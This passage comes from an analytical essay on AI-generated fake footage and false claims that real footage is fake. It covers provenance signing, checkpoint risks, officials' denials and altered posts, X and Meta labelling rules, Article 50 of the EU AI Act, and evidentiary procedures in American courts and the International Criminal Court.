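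Gregory, who has spent over a decade building such tools, calls the separation of trust from identity one of the strengths of Apple's design. That experience makes Gregory well placed to judge the design, but also inclined to welcome it. Goldman, however, covers a report that warned of privacy risks in the C2PA standard, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes software developers' objection that the anonymity of a Reference Image depends on Apple's cloud. A witness has to trust that Apple's servers keep no link between a picture and a phone, and that no court or government will make the company create one.

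Google warns that its tool may not treat credentials as valid if the product that made them is not on C2PA's list of conforming products. A checker who sees "invalid" beside a genuine recording from a small activist app may well assume the recording is fake, which would leave the witness worse off than having no credentials.

#### Checkpoints and shutdowns

Provenance records and watermarks do not protect someone whose phone is searched. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the Iranian crackdown of January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone whose camera roll held protest footage. The footage itself put people in danger, no matter whose name was attached to it. Encryption hides footage from a quick look, but guards can force someone to unlock an app, and having an app made for recording abuses may itself arouse suspicion.

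The proof is also strongest in the original file, which is what a frightened witness most wants to delete. Apple's signed data stays on the phone until the owner develops it, then remains among the deleted photos for up to 30 days. A witness who deletes only the visible photograph before reaching a checkpoint may still be carrying the evidence, but clearing everything means losing it.

Sending an exact copy abroad and then wiping the phone would solve both problems, but it requires a connection. When the authorities cut the internet, a phone can still sign a picture, but it can't send the picture, develop it on Apple's servers or collect the timestamp that fixes the latest time it could have been taken. If a phone lost its connection on 8 January and regained it on 15 January, its signed record might show only that someone took the picture during that week. BBC Verify's journalists faced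 the same uncertainty with unsigned videos.

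## Who has to prove that footage is real or fake

A witness whose phone never digitally signed the footage, or who had to delete the original, may have only a copy of the clip. How much that matters depends on who has the burden of proof, and so loses if neither side proves its case. Courts have rules for assigning this burden. Platforms have rules about labelling fakes but few about wrongly calling real footage fake, and politicians have none for their public statements.

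### When a president calls images fake

On 21 October 2026, four days after the riots in France, President Macron told reporters in Qatar that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He didn't identify the images or explain how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

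Macron was right that such images existed. Fact-checkers had already exposed the still of the naked couple and the synthetic video of the Eiffel Tower burning, so his staff could have named both. He didn't call any real recording fake, and there is no proof that he gained a liar's dividend. But the looting embarrassed his government, and anyone who wanted to dismiss real footage of it could now quote the president.

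Suppose a viewer has seen ten clips of the riots, eight real and two fake. If an official truthfully announces that two of the ten are fake but doesn't say which, the viewer has reason to think each clip has a 20% chance of being fake. The viewer would then doubt the real clips and still mostly believe the fake ones. Identifying the two fakes would correct both mistakes.

In the same answer Macron denied that "hordes of migrants and Islamists" had invaded France. As Popular AI points out, even genuine footage of violence doesn't establish who took part or why. Macron's denial could be correct even if every viral image were real, so linking it to AI fakes only made it easier for his critics to attack.

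### A standard for official denials

Popular AI proposes that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, give a method of checking that others can repeat, and correct the claim if it proves wrong. Macron's remark did not name a clip. It was clear which morgue footage Tanzania's health ministry meant, but the ministry gave no method of checking.

The Iranian judiciary named a specific video of political prisoners and correctly called it synthetic, but then used that finding to dismiss evidence about the treatment of prisoners in general. An official can therefore meet all three conditions and still mislead people, so the standard needs a fourth condition limiting the claim to the clip the official has checked.

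The main objection to naming a fake is that doing so shows it to more people, and for an obscure fake this is right. If 2,000 people have seen a fake, and half of them believe it, it has 1,000 believers. If a president then names it to an audience of 5 million, and 1% of them later remember the picture but forget the correction, the president has added 50,000 more.

The case against naming a fake is much weaker once the fake has spread. The clip of flags on the Eiffel Tower had more than six million views. If half of those viewers believed it, the same announcement would need to convince only 2% of them that the clip was fake to do more good than harm. Officials can also describe a fake in words, or send people to a fact-check, without reposting the picture. If every fake is too obscure to name, officials have little reason to mention AI images at all.

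Officials may also doubt a clip before they can prove it is fake, or rely on sources they can't reveal. They can still identify the clip and say that nobody has confirmed it, as an honest newsroom would.

### Officials who publish altered images

In July 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of seized drugs on Facebook. Residents noticed that it looked AI-generated, and the department at first insisted that it was real. It then apologised and explained that an officer had used ChatGPT to add the department's patch to a genuine photograph, and that the tool had changed other parts of the picture. The department invited journalists to see the drugs.

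The Westbrook police seem to have believed their denial, since nobody there had noticed the changes to the picture. An official's sincere assurance is therefore weak evidence unless they have compared the published file with the original. The invitation to see the drugs was much better evidence, because the drugs existed independently of the picture.

In January 2026 the White House deliberately posted an altered still of a woman whom federal agents had arrested after a protest at a church in Minnesota. The altered image showed her crying, but she looked calm in the original, which the homeland security secretary had posted. A White House official responded to criticism by writing that "the memes will continue". Calling the picture a meme gives the government an excuse for publishing it, but it appeared on an official account with no notice that her expression had been altered.

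Governments also share fake footage of real events. After Israel struck Evin Prison in Tehran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of the attack that forensic analysts later judged to be probably AI-generated, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Anyone who wants to deny that strike, or another one, can now point to the minister's post.

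These institutions also ask the public to take their word when they call other people's footage fake. An altered picture on an official account is a good reason to ask for the original file when the next official denial comes, though it doesn't prove that the denial is false.

### Who has to act first on X

On 3 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, X announced that creators who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of the platform's revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. X did not ban the videos (404 Media, *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage*, 2026).

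X's AI-labeling rule covers only paid creators' videos of armed conflict, a scope that Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls notably narrow. The rule doesn't cover a synthetic video of the Eiffel Tower burning during a riot, or recycled footage of any kind.

X has to find evidence of AI before it stops a payment. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, explain that X relies on file metadata and Community Notes. Mantzarlis searched the published notes for unlabelled AI material about the war. Eleven posts had a note that X displayed, and they had more than 36 million views. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had notes without enough votes to appear. A rule that depends on displayed notes would have missed 78% of these posts and 57% of their views.

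Those notes date from no later than 2 March, the day before the announcement, so the count measures how much the rule could catch, not how well X enforced it. It also includes still images, which the rule does not mention.

There is little evidence that X enforced its policy. Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, reported the following week that fakes were still spreading, many of them from paid accounts. X did not answer when they asked how many accounts had lost payments. One paid account ignored a request from X's head of product, Nikita Bier, to label its AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire. The video passed two million views. The only available figure on enforcement comes from a machine-written summary, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026), which describes action against 31 accounts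 that a single user had hacked. X would presumably have acted against hacked accounts under any policy.

X closed the revenue-sharing programme in September and replaced it with one that rewards original posts. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* lists the March rule among X's current restrictions but describes only suspension from the old programme, so it is unclear whether the penalty applies to the new one.

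In November, X showed advertisers a different approach. An automated system will label posts that may contain AI material, explain why it flagged them, and let creators contest the label, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). X hopes to use creators' replies to improve the system.

The new labels reverse the burden of proof. Under the March rule, X needed evidence before a creator lost anything. Now the creator has to respond to an automated finding that is already public, and Hutchinson notes that users may be less likely to share a flagged post. A professional creator can reply within minutes, but someone who reposted a clip from a blacked-out city can't answer questions about the camera, and the person who filmed it may be offline. If few such people contest their labels, X will get the fewest corrections on the footage its system is most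 likely to misjudge.

### The Haifa video and Meta's labels

On 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted a synthetic video of wrecked buildings, captioned as live from Haifa, Israel. The page, whose owner was in the Philippines, had 161,000 followers and was eligible to earn money from its audience. The video got more than 700,000 views.

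Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's systems did not pass it to a human reviewer. The same day, software queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. One of the users appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions.

Meta has three labels for AI-made or altered material. It can add the mildest, "AI Info", automatically to still images whose metadata shows AI use, but video gets it only if the person posting discloses the AI use or Meta's policy staff intervene. The other two, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are for material likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's policy staff can apply them, and nobody had sent them the Haifa video.

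The Board ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label to the video. It did not think Meta had to remove the video, because false footage of damage in Haifa was unlikely to cause imminent violence. Meta argued that too much time had passed for a label to matter, but the Board found other copies on Meta's platforms weeks later, none of them labelled. After the Board asked about the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts that ran it, which removed the page and the video.

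Meta's system fails here because it relies first on people to disclose that they used AI, and those trying to deceive have the least reason to do so. As the Board points out, someone posing as a news outlet will not admit to using AI. Meta can penalise people for not disclosing it, but only after repeated failures and a special review, and it has not published the criteria.

The Board made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May. Mansour, the Board's co-chair, describes the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, so the account comes from a disappointed party. The specific entries in the third row follow from the other answers.

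| Meta's answer | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Declined | A separate set of rules for AI-generated content |
| Already existing practice | Quick review of dangerous falsehoods without waiting for outside partners |
| Partly implemented | Credentials and watermarks on Meta's own AI output; visible credentials across its platforms; better detection tools |
| Under study | More frequent "High Risk" labels; published penalties for not disclosing AI |

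The two recommendations under study would have made the most difference to the Haifa video. Mansour adds that some earlier recommendations have been under study for more than two years.

Almost all of the Board's proposals concern fakes that people take for real. None would require Meta to label a post that wrongly calls real footage synthetic, like the one about the graves at Minab. Visible credentials could help a witness whose camera signs video, but few cameras do.

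### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that supply AI generators, must mark synthetic output in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use AI systems for professional purposes, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, so it includes a realistic synthetic video of the Eiffel Tower on fire.

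Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). A generator launched before August could therefore still lawfully produce unmarked video during the French riots. Material made before 2 August needs no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*.

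The EU AI Act's exemption for material an editor has reviewed covers only AI-written text, though Cooley's summary can be read as extending it to deepfakes. A broadcaster that shows a synthetic scene of a riot therefore has to disclose that it is synthetic, even if an editor approved the report. Someone who makes the same clip at home as a joke does not have to disclose it, because the Act does not count personal use as deployment.

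Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires nothing from a person who calls a real recording fake. A ministry can dismiss a real video of a police shooting without breaking it, and the video never had an AI mark in the first place. Popular AI describes a double standard in which officials demand disclosure from creators but expect people to accept officials' accusations without evidence.

Supporters of the law could answer that marking fakes protects real footage indirectly, because an unmarked clip would then deserve a good deal of trust. This works only if the people who make fakes of riots use generators that comply. If 40 of 100 clips are synthetic and 90% of those carry a readable mark, only 4 of the 64 unmarked clips are synthetic, or about 6%. If only a quarter of the 40 fakes carry a mark, a third of the unmarked clips are synthetic. A ministry can always suggest that a particular video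 came from a generator that doesn't comply.

### What a claim of fakery can achieve in court

The side that offers a recording in court has to show that it is what they claim. In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording authentic. The person who filmed it can testify, or someone who was there can confirm that it shows the scene accurately. A technician can certify that a copy has the same hash as the original. The other side can still argue to the jury that the recording is fake.

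In the first trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested that video evidence might include deepfakes. The jury still convicted Reffitt on every count.

A vague technical objection was more successful in the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who shot three people during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in 2020. When a prosecutor wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad, the defence objected that Apple's software might use AI to alter the picture. The judge told the prosecution to show that it did not, and allowed only a short break to find an expert. Jurors then watched the video without the zoom, although the defence had proved nothing about the software.

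#### A proposal for the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries war crimes and crimes against humanity, has not yet ruled on a fully argued claim that evidence is AI-generated. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. The side offering the footage explains where it came from, how investigators collected and stored it, and any AI processing they know of.
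2. The side objecting gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular item. That AI can fake videos is not enough.
3. The judges choose a response in proportion to the doubt and to the importance of the footage. They might order disclosure of the original, hear an expert, give the footage less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

A missing original, conflicting versions or a source with a record of spreading altered material would each be a concrete reason to doubt footage. A screenshot of a detector score would not be enough by itself, and neither would missing content credentials, which Dashti treats as normally neutral for footage from a war zone.

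The second step matters because making a claim takes far less work than refuting it. In a hypothetical case, a prosecutor has 200 videos, and a full forensic examination costs €5,000 per video. If a defence lawyer could demand an examination of every video with a single sentence, the total cost would be €1 million. If only the ten videos the lawyer had a concrete reason to doubt were examined, the cost would be €50,000, and the experts could spend their time on the videos that need it.

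Defendants could object that the second step makes them prove their innocence, which the court's founding treaty forbids. Dashti answers that the accused only has to give a reason, not proof, and that a failed objection doesn't establish that the footage is genuine. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without making them prove it. This answer is convincing as long as giving a reason stays easy. If judges began to expect an expert report before considering an objection, a poor defendant would in practice have to disprove the video.

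The procedure suits bystander footage well. One example is the genuine video of the Minneapolis shooting and the AI-sharpened frame in which an agent has no head. An objection to the frame would easily pass the second step, and the judges could set the frame aside and use the original video. An objection that someone had altered a copy would not justify excluding the bystander's own file. But the procedure can't reveal that an event was staged, and neither can a camera's signature.

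#### Draft rules in the United States

The US federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a similar rule, known as Rule 901(c). The side challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated it. The side offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than the ordinary one. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

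The proposal it did publish that August, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-produced conclusions that no expert presents, such as a detector's result for a video. It would not govern a claim that the video itself is fake. It could not take effect before December 2027, even if it passed every later stage.

The American draft requires more of the objector than Dashti does. A protester on trial might notice that a police video skips several seconds. That is a concrete reason for doubt, but probably not enough for a court to find that AI fabricated the video. The original file would settle the matter, and the police have it. Dashti would have judges consider ordering its disclosure before they reject the objection as too vague. Under the American draft, the protester would need to obtain the file through the ordinary disclosure rules before making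 the challenge.
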